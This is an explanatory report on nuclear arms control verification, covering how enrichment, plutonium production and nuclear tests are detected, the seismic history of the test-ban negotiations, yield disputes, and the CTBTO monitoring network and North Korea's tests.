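# Nuclear arms control and verification: how weapons programmes are detected, and what another technology would have to match

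## How a nuclear weapon is made and what each step gives away

Nuclear arms control is the set of agreements in which states limit their nuclear weapons by setting rules on who may own them, how many may be ready for use, and whether anyone may test them. The parties seldom trust each other, so most of these agreements include some way to check compliance. Monitoring means collecting information about what a state is doing, with or without its cooperation. Verification means using that information to judge whether the state is keeping to its agreement.

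A government that limits its own weapons runs a risk if its rival secretly does not. A common view is therefore that it will sign an agreement only if cheating would probably be detected early enough to respond. Baker (2023) argues in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that where checking is weak, a would-be cheat has less to fear, and even an honest state has a motive to cheat first in case the other side is about to. But governments have also signed agreements without inspections, such as the 1972 convention against biological weapons, so the claim needs testing against cases. This section starts with what a weapons programme physically has to do, and what escapes from it along the way.

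### Three families of agreement

The 1963 test ban treaty prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but left underground tests legal. The comprehensive treaty of 1996 would ban all nuclear tests, but it has never entered into force.

Non-proliferation agreements commit states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them. Under the main agreement, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, these states accept safeguards, which are the accounting, inspections, seals and cameras that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

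The remaining family of treaties, between the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, limited deployed missiles and bombers. Most of these treaties mainly counted delivery vehicles. Later ones also capped deployed warheads, at 1,550 on each side in the 2010 treaty, but did not count those in storage. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, attribute this to the fear of a surprise attack, in which stored warheads could play no part. By April 2026 the last of these treaties had expired, and nothing had replaced it.

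### Enriching uranium

Natural uranium is 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235, and only uranium-235 can sustain the chain reaction that a bomb needs. A state can either concentrate the uranium-235 or turn some of the uranium-238 into plutonium, which can also sustain a chain reaction. *Technical Aspects of Nuclear Proliferation* (1993), a study by the US Congress's former Office of Technology Assessment, ranks producing either material as the hardest stage of a weapons programme and, apart from a test explosion, the most visible.

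Enrichment means concentrating the uranium-235. A mill turns ore into a concentrate called yellowcake, and a conversion plant turns the yellowcake into uranium hexafluoride, which becomes a gas at about 57°C. The enrichment plant then separates two kinds of uranium atom that are chemically identical and barely differ in weight. Each stage separates them only slightly, so the plant needs many stages. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Environmental Monitoring for Nuclear Safeguards* (1995) puts the number needed for weapon material at perhaps 3,000 with gaseous diffusion, the older method, and about 60 with centrifuges, which are fast-spinning cylinders that work side by side in large numbers at each stage.

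Fuel for most power stations contains 3 to 5% uranium-235. Uranium counts as highly enriched from 20%, and bomb designers want far more than that. Although reactor fuel is much less enriched than bomb material, making it takes more than half of the separative work (the measure of enrichment effort) needed for bomb material, so a state that already has a stock of such fuel has less than half of the work left.

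Purchases are often the first sign. Centrifuge builders need unusually strong steels and electrical converters that raise the frequency of the mains supply, and intelligence services and export-control officials watch for these orders. A full set of such goods is stronger evidence than any single item, because nearly every item also has an innocent use. Satellites can photograph the building and any guards or fences that an ordinary factory would not need. They may also detect the waste heat from a large diffusion plant, but heat is a less dependable sign because a centrifuge plant gives off little.

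Enrichment plants also leak uranium hexafluoride, which reacts with moisture in the air and settles as fine particles that keep the enrichment level of the gas. In environmental sampling, inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth or collect soil, water and leaves. Laboratories can identify the isotopes in less than a billionth of a gram. A speck of highly enriched uranium in a plant that supposedly makes only reactor fuel is strong evidence that the plant has at some point enriched uranium beyond what that fuel needs.

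All this works best when inspectors can get inside, or at least close. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that a small centrifuge plant with good filters, making enough material for one or two bombs a year, "could be quite difficult to detect". In its 1993 study, the office guessed that a plant producing 30 kg of highly enriched uranium a year would cost $2 million to $5 million in a country that had already mastered centrifuges, although building it in secret might add a good deal to that.

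### Breeding plutonium

The other route, which uses plutonium, needs no enrichment. Natural uranium can fuel a reactor that uses graphite or heavy water to slow its neutrons. Some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs a neutron and decays into plutonium-239. If the fuel stays in too long, some of that plutonium absorbs more neutrons and turns into heavier kinds of plutonium that make a bomb harder to design, so a weapons programme takes its fuel out early. In an ordinary power reactor, this requires frequent shutdowns, which inspectors notice.

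All reactors produce heat. One that makes 8 kg of plutonium a year gives off about 30 megawatts, which infrared sensors on satellites or high-flying aircraft can detect even where it warms the surroundings by only a few degrees. A builder could make this heat harder to distinguish by putting the reactor beside a conventional power station. The heat is easier to notice in open country, where secrecy and safety would otherwise favour building the reactor.

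The plutonium is still inside intensely radioactive fuel and has to be extracted by reprocessing. Workers behind shielding chop up the fuel, dissolve it in acid and draw off the plutonium with solvents. Chopping and dissolving the fuel releases gases it has held since it was in the reactor, including krypton-85. This gas is difficult to trap because it hardly reacts with anything, and its half-life of 10.8 years leaves time to sample it. Measurements at the American plant at Savannah River suggested that detectors might register krypton-85 from even a small plant 10 kilometres away or more.

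According to the 1995 study, the two routes are about equally difficult overall, but the plutonium route is easier to detect. A reactor gives off heat that shows up in the infrared and a reprocessing plant leaks gases, both to a greater degree than a small centrifuge hall. A state that fears discovery therefore has a reason to prefer centrifuges. Sampling the air over whole regions could help, but plumes shift with the wind, and catching them would take many stations and a great deal of laboratory work. In 2016 the review *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs* found that nobody had yet deployed a robust system for finding secret plants through their emissions, because of cost, the limits of detectors and the simplicity of countermeasures.

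### From metal to missile

Once the material exists, the next steps are harder to detect. The simplest design, the gun type, fires one piece of highly enriched uranium into another and does not require tests with conventional explosives. An implosion bomb, which squeezes its core with a shell of explosive, does require them, usually many. Someone close enough might see instrumented firing bunkers, or bright streamers of burning uranium if the designers have used natural uranium in place of the real core. But developers of anti-tank ammunition also fire uranium, and their test ranges look much the same. Final assembly can take place in a small building.

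A nuclear test is unambiguous evidence of a weapons programme. Satellites can detect the double flash of an explosion above ground, and seismometers record the ground motion from one below it. Each system has a detection threshold, the smallest event it reliably detects. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment judged that explosions above 10 kilotons (the force of 10,000 tons of TNT) would be very hard to hide almost anywhere in the world, and that a coordinated worldwide network could lower that threshold to about 1 kiloton. But a competent designer can be confident that a crude fission bomb will work without testing it, so a weapons programme may never produce this evidence.

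Testing matters more to a state that wants light weapons. The two bombs dropped on Japan each weighed over 4,000 kg, too much for practically any missile that a developing country had in the early 1990s. Delivery systems can also be detected. Radar can track missile test flights, and silos, submarines and bombers are big enough for satellites to count.

### How much material, and how soon

Safeguards concentrate on the material because it is the bottleneck, and inspectors need a threshold for how much is of concern. In its 2022 safeguards glossary, the IAEA calls this threshold the significant quantity. It is roughly the amount at which the possibility of a state making a bomb cannot be ruled out, allowing for material lost in manufacture. The threshold is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

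A bomb could contain less plutonium than the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kg. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg. If the IAEA adopted that figure, its inspectors would have to visit about twice as often, which the agency could hardly afford. The 8 kg figure is therefore partly a budget decision, and a state could in principle divert enough plutonium for a skilfully designed weapon while staying below the threshold that inspections are meant to detect.

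Inspectors also come more often when the material is closer to being usable in a weapon. The glossary assumes that a state has everything else ready, including the factories and the non-nuclear parts, and estimates how long it would take to turn each kind of material into finished metal components. Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in metal form takes 7 to 10 days, and pure oxides take one to three weeks. Spent reactor fuel takes one to three months, and uranium enriched below 20% takes three to twelve months. A warning a month after a theft may therefore still be useful if the material was spent fuel, but it is too late if the material was metal.

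These sums apply to sites that a state has declared to inspectors, not to undeclared ones. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that 137 states had accepted both comprehensive safeguards and an Additional Protocol in 2024. The protocol gives inspectors wider information and access so that they can look for undeclared work. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of these states. For 61 others, it could confirm this only for declared material.

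### Noticed, identified, answered

To stop a weapons programme, someone must notice a trace of it, identify what produced the trace, and act on the finding. A satellite may register a warm building, but very few traces are enough on their own to identify their source. Analysts usually have to combine the heat with other evidence, such as a shipping record or a wipe sample, to tell whether the building holds a reactor or a steelworks. Safeguards can warn of a programme but cannot stop it, and governments and the United Nations decide how to respond. An agreement can fail at any of these steps, and a better sensor helps only with the first, or at most the first two.

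Noticing and identifying can each fail through a missed detection, where a violation raises no alarm, or a false alarm, where there is no violation. Nuclear accounting shows why it is hard to reduce one without increasing the other. Inspectors compare the amount of material they measure in a plant with the amount expected from the records, and the two rarely agree because no measurement is exact. If a plant handles 800 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 8 kg, which is one significant quantity. If inspectors raise the alarm at every gap of 2 kg, they will frequently accuse honest operators, but if they wait for a gap of 20 kg, they may miss the loss of enough plutonium for two bombs.

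False alarms also accumulate because most plants follow the rules. Suppose one plant in 200 is breaking them, and a test catches 95% of violators but wrongly flags 5% of compliant plants. The test will probably catch the violator, but it will also flag about ten compliant plants, so any one alarm is far more likely to be false than true. Samples can also be contaminated. In the inspections of Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, a scientist from an American laboratory apparently carried particles of nuclear material from home to several sites, where they turned up in the samples.

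The IAEA has had numerical goals for missed detections and false alarms since 1977, when an advisory group proposed a probability for detection and one for false alarms to go with the significant quantity and the detection time. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* stresses that the group offered these values as provisional guidelines for planning, not as requirements. Mayhew and colleagues describe the standard in arms control as an acceptable probability of detecting a significant violation, with each state deciding for itself what "acceptable" and "significant" mean.

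### Why the length of a programme matters

A probability of detection is meaningful only for a stated period of time. Suppose a secret programme has a 10% chance of being discovered each month, independently of the other months. The chance that it stays hidden for n months is 0.9ⁿ, so the chance that it is discovered by then is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 27% after three months and 92% after two years.

Doubling the monthly chance of discovery from 10% to 20% still leaves a three-month programme with about an even chance of staying hidden (discovery stands at 49%). Halving it from 10% to 5% still gives a two-year programme a 71% chance of being discovered. A long programme with a weak signal can therefore be easier to detect than a short one with a strong signal. This is a large part of what makes nuclear weapons checkable, because the heavy equipment takes years to build. One estimate in the 1993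 study is that a production reactor of several hundred megawatts takes five to seven years, and that designing and building it requires some 200 to 275 engineers and technicians, any of whom might talk.

Discovery also has to come early enough for the other side to respond. If a response takes six months, the two-year programme must be discovered in its first 18 months, which lowers the chance of discovering it in time from 92% to 85%. For the three-month programme the chance is zero, because the programme is finished before a response could be.

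The weakness of this calculation is that it treats each month's chance of detection as independent. If satellites miss a plant in March because it lies under a mountain, they will miss it in April too. Suppose that half of all secret programmes run a 20% monthly risk of detection and the other half run none. The average risk in the first month is still 10%, but the chance of having found a given programme after two years is just under 50%, and more months of looking in the same way will never raise it above 50%. A different method, such as a wipe sample or an informer, might find programmes in the other half.

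## The test ban negotiations, 1958 to 1996: telling explosions from earthquakes

Unlike a secret enrichment plant, a nuclear test is over in less than a second, so monitors get only one chance to detect it. From 1958 to 1996 governments argued over whether monitoring was reliable enough to support a ban on all tests. Explosions in the air or under water were fairly easy to detect, because their sound waves, radio waves or radioactive debris travel a long way. An underground test deep enough to trap its debris sends out only vibrations through the rock, as an earthquake does. About 7,500 earthquakes a year reach magnitude 4, which is roughly the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion in Nevada.

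### How an explosion differs from an earthquake

Explosions and earthquakes both produce several kinds of wave. P waves squeeze and stretch the rock along their direction of travel, as sound does in air. S waves shake it from side to side and travel more slowly. Surface waves are slower still and spread along the ground.

Seismologists first work out where the event happened. P waves reach near stations before distant ones, and arrival times from four stations are enough to solve for the four unknowns: latitude, longitude, depth and time of origin. Seismologists can also check the depth using energy that travels upward, bounces off the ground above the source and arrives shortly after the direct wave. A longer gap means a deeper source. These calculations depend on knowing how fast waves travel through the local rock. In December 1961 the United States exploded a 3-kiloton device called Gnome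 about 350 metres down in New Mexico. Analysts estimated its depth at about 130 kilometres, which would have marked it as an earthquake.

With good data, location and depth are enough to identify most seismic events. *Identifying Seismic Events*, a chapter of the Office of Technology Assessment's 1988 study of seismic verification, treats any event reliably located below 15 kilometres as an earthquake, since the deepest nuclear tests until then had been at about 2.5 kilometres. An event under the ocean that sends no sound through the water is also an earthquake. According to the study's *Executive Summary*, more than 90% of seismic events in the Soviet Union were either too deep to be nuclear tests or in implausible places for them.

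For the rest, analysts look at how the source moved. An explosion pushes outward in all directions from a small spot. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other along a fault, over a much larger area. The sliding produces mostly shear waves, and the larger source makes the waves longer. As a result, an earthquake usually has much stronger surface waves than an explosion whose P waves are equally strong.

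Seismologists express this difference with two magnitudes. Body-wave magnitude (mb) is measured from P waves with a period of about one second, and surface-wave magnitude (Ms) from surface waves with a period of about 20 seconds. Both scales are logarithmic, so one unit means a tenfold difference in the size of the wave. In Nevada, the surface waves of earthquakes were on average more than six times as large as those of explosions with the same mb (Richards and Zavales, 1996, *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*). The gap was far wider for Longshot, an 80-kiloton device the United States exploded in the Aleutian Islands in 1965. Its Ms was 3.9, whereas an earthquake with the same mb would have had an Ms of about 6.1.

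The comparison works less well for small events, because background noise hides their surface waves. It also can't separate nuclear from chemical explosions, which push outward in the same way. Miners set off chemical explosions all the time, but rarely above a kiloton, and they usually fire many small charges in quick succession, which can leave a recognisable pattern. Identifying an event therefore takes a stronger signal than detecting it, by about half a unit of magnitude according to the Office of Technology Assessment.

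### Geneva, 1958

Negotiators in the 1950s did not yet have the comparison of magnitudes. From 1 July to 21 August 1958, a Conference of Experts met in Geneva to work out whether a test ban could be policed. Scoville recounts in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* that the United States, Britain, France and Canada sent a single team, while the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania sent separate delegations. The experts had data from only one underground nuclear explosion, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test in Nevada the year before.

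The experts accepted only one way of telling explosions from earthquakes, which was the direction in which the ground first moved. An explosion pushes rock away on every side, so the ground should first move up at every station. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so the ground should first move down at some stations. One clear downward first movement therefore rules out an explosion, but upward movement at every station does not prove one, because an earthquake may have moved the ground down only where there were no stations. The first movement is also often too faint to read.

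The smaller the test a network had to detect, the more stations it needed. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events down to one kiloton would take about 650 stations, which the Soviet side said it could not accept. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten seismometers, and ten ships. He expected it to identify 90% of the earthquakes equivalent to 5 kilotons or more. The conference recommended a system along these lines. According to Physics Today, its report called "a workable and effective control system" technically feasible.

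Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the events that remained unidentified. The experts estimated that each year 20 to 100 earthquakes on land would look the same as a 5-kiloton test. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*, a team would have to search 40 to 80 square miles for each one. The conference did not settle who could order a visit. The Western side wanted every unidentified event inspected, while the Soviet side wanted a commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member.

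The agreement on the science lasted less than five months. In October 1958 the United States set off eight more underground explosions, two of which gave useful seismic data, and in January 1959 its negotiators announced that the network would identify tests reliably only if they were about 20 kilotons or larger. American seismologists had concluded that Rainier's magnitude was nearer 4.1 than 4.25. If a test of a given size produces a weaker signal, analysts have to distinguish it from smaller earthquakes, which are more common. Carl Romney, a seismologist with the US Air Force, told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would look like 5-kiloton explosions, 100 to 500 of them in the Soviet Union and China.

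These figures were badly wrong. Richards and Zavales report that by the early 1970s seismologists had found that the number for the Soviet Union and China was approximately zero. The correction to Rainier could not alone have produced so large an increase, because later earthquake counts imply that lowering the magnitude by 0.2 adds only about 50% more earthquakes. Romney also assumed some 20,000 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more, where later counts gave 7,500, and he underestimated the network's ability to detect small events.

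Soviet delegates at first dismissed the new data because the seismometers were not the model the experts had specified. They later objected, with better reason, that the American average included stations 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres away. The Earth's structure weakens the waves at that distance, so including those stations lowered the magnitudes.

The National Academies' *Nuclear Arms Control* reports that Washington opponents of a ban treated the new findings as conclusive proof that nobody could verify one. They also pointed to decoupling, which means exploding a device in a large underground cavity to weaken the seismic signal.

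### Three inspections or ten

In February 1960 the United States proposed to ban only underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75, with about 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union accepted the magnitude in March, but without a quota of inspections and on condition that smaller tests stopped too. American experts took 4.75 to mean a yield of about 20 kilotons. That magnitude later proved to correspond to about 10 kilotons in Nevada and only 2.5 at the main Soviet test site, so the Soviet Union had accepted a much stricter limit than the United States thought it was offering.

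The two sides then bargained over the quota. In 1961 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year. By the winter of 1962–63 President Kennedy was asking for eight to ten and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was offering two or three. The American figure had fallen partly because the science had improved. Better records cut the estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from about 100 a year to about 40, and the Americans now expected only 10 to 15 events a year to remain unidentified.

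A rough calculation shows why the number of inspections mattered. Suppose that 15 events a year remain unidentified and one of them is a secret test. If inspectors choose sites at random, three visits give them a 20% chance of going to the right place and ten visits give them a 67% chance. Their chances would be better in practice because they would start with the most suspicious events, and a state that tested repeatedly would run the risk each time. But inspectors who reached the right area might still not find the evidence.

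The Soviet leadership also saw each inspection visit as an opportunity for espionage. This is known as the transparency-security trade-off, in which access that proves compliance may also expose a state to spying or attack. Sealed automatic seismometers on Soviet soil might have eased the problem, and in late 1962 Moscow offered three. American negotiators thought seven might be enough, but would not accept the devices as a replacement for inspections.

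### What the 1963 treaty left out

In July 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up on a full ban and, within about ten days, agreed on a partial one, which allows underground tests as long as they spread no radioactive debris beyond the testing state's borders. The treaty's five articles do not cover verification. The parties assumed that each state's own satellites and other remote sensors, known as national technical means, would be enough.

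The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned only the tests that its parties could observe from a distance. Fallout dropped sharply, but weapons development continued. Over the next three decades the nuclear powers conducted more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff had made a large underground programme one of their conditions for supporting the treaty.

Whether seismology prevented a full ban is disputed. Negotiators in 1963 had some reason for caution, because the Gnome test had just shown how wrong a depth estimate could be and seismologists were only beginning to publish the surface-wave results. But even then, science was only part of the trouble. The Soviet Union had no seismological reason to refuse more than three inspections, and Kennedy doubted that the Senate would approve a full ban with any number of inspections.

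After the 1960s the scientific explanation is much weaker. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the end of that decade monitoring had reached the standard the United States had wanted in 1963, even though the Geneva network was never built, yet there was no full ban until 1996. Van der Vink and Paine argue in *The Politics of Verification* (1993) that the main obstacle in the 1980s was that American administrations wanted to keep testing, and that officials exaggerated the uncertainties of seismology to gain time. They were not neutral, since Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group involved in the dispute. But they quote a Pentagon official who described the tactic in much the same terms just after leaving office in 1988. The clearest evidence comes from a quarrel over the size of Soviet tests.

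### From magnitude to yield

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The head of the American arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons. President Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, and the Secretary of Defense then insisted on 150. Foreign seismic stations could easily detect explosions of any of these sizes, but verifying the treaty also required measuring their yields.

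Analysts do this by comparing magnitudes with the yields of explosions whose size they already know, which gives an equation of the form mb = a + b log Y, where Y is the yield in kilotons and the logarithm is to base 10. The constants depend on the site. Richards and Zavales give two published versions:

- Nevada: mb = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y
- Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan: mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

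For a Soviet test of magnitude 6.1, the Nevada constants give log Y = (6.1 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.69, a yield of about 490 kilotons, which is more than three times the limit. The Semipalatinsk constants give log Y = (6.1 − 4.45) / 0.75 = 2.2, a yield of about 160 kilotons, which is within measurement error of a legal test.

Explosions of the same size produce different seismic magnitudes in Nevada and at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, because the rock beneath the two test sites differs. Nevada is geologically young, and the hot, perhaps partly molten rock below the test site absorbs much of the energy of P waves. The rock below Semipalatinsk is old, cold and solid, and transmits them well. A 150-kiloton explosion would therefore have a magnitude of about 5.7 in Nevada and 6.1 in Kazakhstan.

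American seismologists had evidence of this effect well before the treaty. When they converted Longshot's magnitude with the Nevada formula, they got 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton explosion. Yet when the limit took effect in 1976, the Air Force began to report Soviet tests well above it, and the Carter administration protested privately. In 1977 the Air Force's scientific panel agreed that the figures needed a correction, but chose one about half as large as the data suggested, which left a higher risk of false alarms. According to van der Vink and Paine, the panel wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test.

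*Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) puts the official correction at 0.2 units of magnitude and the right one for Semipalatinsk at about 0.45. Under its Nevada formula, log Y = 1.25 mb − 4.95, a magnitude of 6.1 gives about 470 kilotons with no correction, about 270 after subtracting 0.2, and about 130 after subtracting 0.45. With the official correction, a test that kept to the treaty could look nearly twice as large as the treaty allowed. During the 1980s the Reagan administration repeatedly accused Moscow of "likely" violations.

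Surface waves offered an independent check, because the hot rock under Nevada barely weakens them. Evernden and Marsh calculated the yields of 33 Soviet explosions from both kinds of wave. For the Semipalatinsk tests, the two sets of yields agreed best with a correction of about 0.45. Even with that correction, the five largest tests came out at 155 to 195 kilotons. They may have slightly exceeded the limit, or the formula may have been slightly inaccurate for that rock. The treaty allowed for one or two small accidental breaches a year.

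The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had estimated yields above the treaty's limit of 150 kilotons, and that the same methods gave estimates above the limit for roughly as many American tests. If both countries were testing up to the limit, measurement error alone would produce this pattern. The office concluded that Soviet testing was consistent with the treaty.

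### Two kinds of error

American officials also argued that seismology was too imprecise to verify the 150-kiloton limit. The uncertainty was usually given as a factor of two, meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A Defense Department witness told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might really be 300, as if a country could exploit the whole range to cheat.

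But a state cannot control whether random error makes a test look larger or smaller. A 300-kiloton test has about one chance in 40 of appearing to be 150 kilotons or less. A 200-kiloton test has about one chance in five, and the chance that five such tests all appear to be 150 kilotons or less is about one in 3,000. Random error also shrinks when analysts combine independent measurements. If each of n methods has an uncertainty factor of K, their combined factor is K raised to the power 1/√n, so three methods with a factor of two each have a combined factor of about 1.5.

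Neither argument applies to a systematic error, such as the wrong correction for Nevada's rock, because it affects every test in the same direction and averaging more tests does not reduce it. Correcting it requires calibration, which means setting off an explosion of known yield at the site and seeing what magnitude the stations record. The 1974 treaty provided for an exchange of yields from past tests for this purpose, but only once both sides had ratified it. The Senate delayed ratification, partly because some senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately, so the data that would have reduced those doubts did not arrive until 1988.

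### Stations in Kazakhstan and a joint experiment

Private scientists moved faster than governments. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, and together they installed three temporary seismic stations around the Semipalatinsk test site. The Soviet side later set off chemical explosions of known size nearby to help calibrate the stations. A 10-ton explosion showed up clearly at a station 255 kilometres away, even though waves from a large earthquake near New Zealand were arriving at the same time. The project showed that Moscow would allow foreign instruments near its main test site, though a few stations in one region could not show how well a national network would perform. In 1987 the White House rejected a proposal by members of Congress for 12 government-run stations, although it was also complaining that seismologists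 lacked data from inside the Soviet Union.

The administration preferred a method called CORRTEX, in which engineers lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. Officials claimed an accuracy of 30%. But for a test near the limit, an error of one metre in the distance between the cable and the bomb changes the result by about 50 kilotons. The method also works only at an announced explosion, so it is useless against secret tests. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that seismology could measure yield about as well at a calibrated site.

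In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country let the other measure one of its tests. Several dozen Soviet scientists watched the American explosion in Nevada in August. According to press reports that van der Vink and Paine cite, CORRTEX measurements gave a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons, apparently over the limit, while readings from distant Soviet seismic stations gave 140. American officials insisted that the test had been legal. They were probably right, since the excess was well within CORRTEX's stated error, but they had allowed much less for error in Soviet tests. In September an American team measured an explosion at Semipalatinsk, for which one later seismic analysis indicated a yield of 112 kilotons. One test at each site could not show which method was more accurate, and the American government refused to publish the Soviet data.

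The political effect was larger. Each side had now admitted the other's scientists to a nuclear test site, and negotiators wrote on-site measurement into new verification rules for the 1974 treaty. The US Senate approved the treaty unanimously in September 1990.

### The treaty of 1996

Negotiations on a full ban resumed in Geneva in January 1994, and the United Nations General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996. The treaty's International Monitoring System has 170 seismic stations, the same number as in the Geneva plans of 1960. Fifty of them send data continuously, and the other 120 supply it on request to help identify an event. Other stations detect sound in the oceans and the atmosphere or sample the air for radioactivity. The system passes its data to the member states, whose governments judge whether anyone has cheated.

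The treaty also resolves, on paper, the old dispute over inspections. It sets no yearly quota and gives no state a veto. A member may request an inspection based on the network's data, its own national technical means or both, and the inspection goes ahead if 30 of the 51 members of an executive council approve. Inspectors may then search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres.

No such council exists yet. The treaty will enter into force 180 days after 44 named states have all ratified it, and nine have not. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Baker wrote that year that the treaty was not on track to enter into force. A preparatory commission already runs most of the stations and shares their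 data, because this requires only the host countries' consent. It cannot send inspectors to a state that refuses them.

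## North Korea's six tests and the disputed event at Lop Nur

The preparatory commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), itself usually called the CTBTO, has worked in Vienna since 1997. North Korea has given the commission the most practice with its monitoring network, setting off six nuclear explosions between 2006 and 2017 and announcing each one. A tremor on 22 June 2020 near Lop Nur, China's old test site in the western desert, is harder to judge. The United States says it was a secret nuclear test, China denies this, and seismologists outside government cannot tell who is right.

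### The monitoring system in 2026

The complete International Monitoring System will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. Seismometers record vibrations in the ground, and hydroacoustic stations record sound in the oceans. Infrasound stations record the very low sound, inaudible to humans, that a large explosion sends through the atmosphere. Radionuclide stations pump air through filters to collect radioactive particles. Half of these stations will also measure radioactive xenon, a gas that can escape from an underground test even when the particles stay trapped.

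The figures below come from the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). A station counts as certified once it meets the technical specifications.

| Station type | Planned | Certified by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 50 | 45 |
| Auxiliary seismic | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide | 80 | 73 |

Of the 40 planned xenon systems, 32 were in place and 26 were certified. The CTBTO later certified another infrasound station, at Palmer Station in Antarctica, on 5 October 2026, according to the University of Alaska Fairbanks' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system* (2026).

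A certified station may not be working. All 11 hydroacoustic stations were certified at the end of 2025, but the one at Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean had a damaged undersea cable. According to the CTBTO's *HA08 North repaired*, the network reached full hydroacoustic coverage for the first time only after the cable was repaired in 2026. The treaty makes host countries pay for the upkeep of auxiliary seismic stations, which some developing countries struggle to do. Two Indonesian stations came back into operation in 2025 after foreign donors helped.

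The stations send their data to the International Data Centre in Vienna. Software there groups signals from different stations that probably came from the same event, and analysts check the results and publish them in a bulletin. Member states receive both the bulletin and the raw data. In 2025 a group of their experts agreed that a machine-learning program, NET-VISA, should produce the draft that analysts start from.

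The commission's budget for 2026 is $80.6 million plus €58.7 million. Its accounts treat one euro as one dollar, which makes the total $139.3 million, the same as in 2025 despite inflation. Members had paid about 84% of their 2025 dues by the end of that year, compared with about 95% a year earlier. Much of the equipment is reaching the end of its life, and the commission worked on 62 replacement projects in 2025.

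In return, the members get a network that can identify a nuclear explosion of about 500 tons of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. The experts at Geneva in 1958 had hoped for 5 kilotons. Part of the improvement comes from arrays, which are groups of seismometers spread over several kilometres. Adding their records strengthens the signal relative to the noise, because the noise differs between instruments. In theory, the gain is the square root of the number of instruments, so an array of 16 can pick out a signal a quarter as strong as the weakest one a single seismometer can detect. This lowers the detection threshold by 0.6 magnitude units, though Kitov (2026) notes in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* that the gain is smaller in practice.

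The 500-ton figure is a global one, but sensitivity varies from place to place. It also assumes that the explosive energy passes into the surrounding rock in the usual way, which a state hiding a test would want to prevent.

### Six explosions in North Korea

All six North Korean tests took place in tunnels under mountains at Punggye-ri, in the north-east of the country. The table gives body-wave magnitudes from the CTBTO and approximate yield ranges from published estimates.

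| Date | Magnitude | Estimated yield (kilotons) | Radioactive xenon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 4.1 | under 1 | Found, about two weeks later in Canada |
| 25 May 2009 | 4.5 | 2 to 5 | None found |
| 12 February 2013 | 4.9 | 6 to 16 | Found, 55 days later in Japan |
| 6 January 2016 | 4.8 | 7 to 16 | None clearly from the test |
| 9 September 2016 | 5.1 | 15 to 25 | None clearly from the test |
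| 3 September 2017 | 6.1 | 140 to 250 | Traces in South Korea, origin unproven |

The network detected all six North Korean tests, as the CTBTO (2026) pointed out when the dispute over Lop Nur began. The 2006 detection is the most impressive, because that explosion was the smallest and the network was then little more than half built.

Measuring the yields was harder because nobody has set off an explosion of known size at Punggye-ri for foreign seismologists to calibrate against, so they have to guess how well its rock transmits the waves. The 2017 test had a magnitude of 6.1, which corresponds to about 160 kilotons using the formula for Semipalatinsk and about 490 kilotons using the one for Nevada. Most estimates are nearer the lower figure, partly because the mountain is made of hard rock. This uncertainty matters less under a total ban, which a nuclear explosion of any size would violate,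 than it did under a 150-kiloton limit.

Seismologists have also found much smaller events at the site using waveform cross-correlation. A computer slides the recording of an earlier event along new data to find a matching pattern. Two events close together send their waves through the same rock to the same station, so their recordings look alike even when one is much weaker. *Remote monitoring of weak aftershock activity* reports that this method detected an aftershock about two days after the September 2016 test, which the routine software had missed.

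*Remote monitoring of weak aftershock activity with waveform cross correlation* (2016) puts the method's limit at about magnitude 2 for the stations nearest Punggye-ri.

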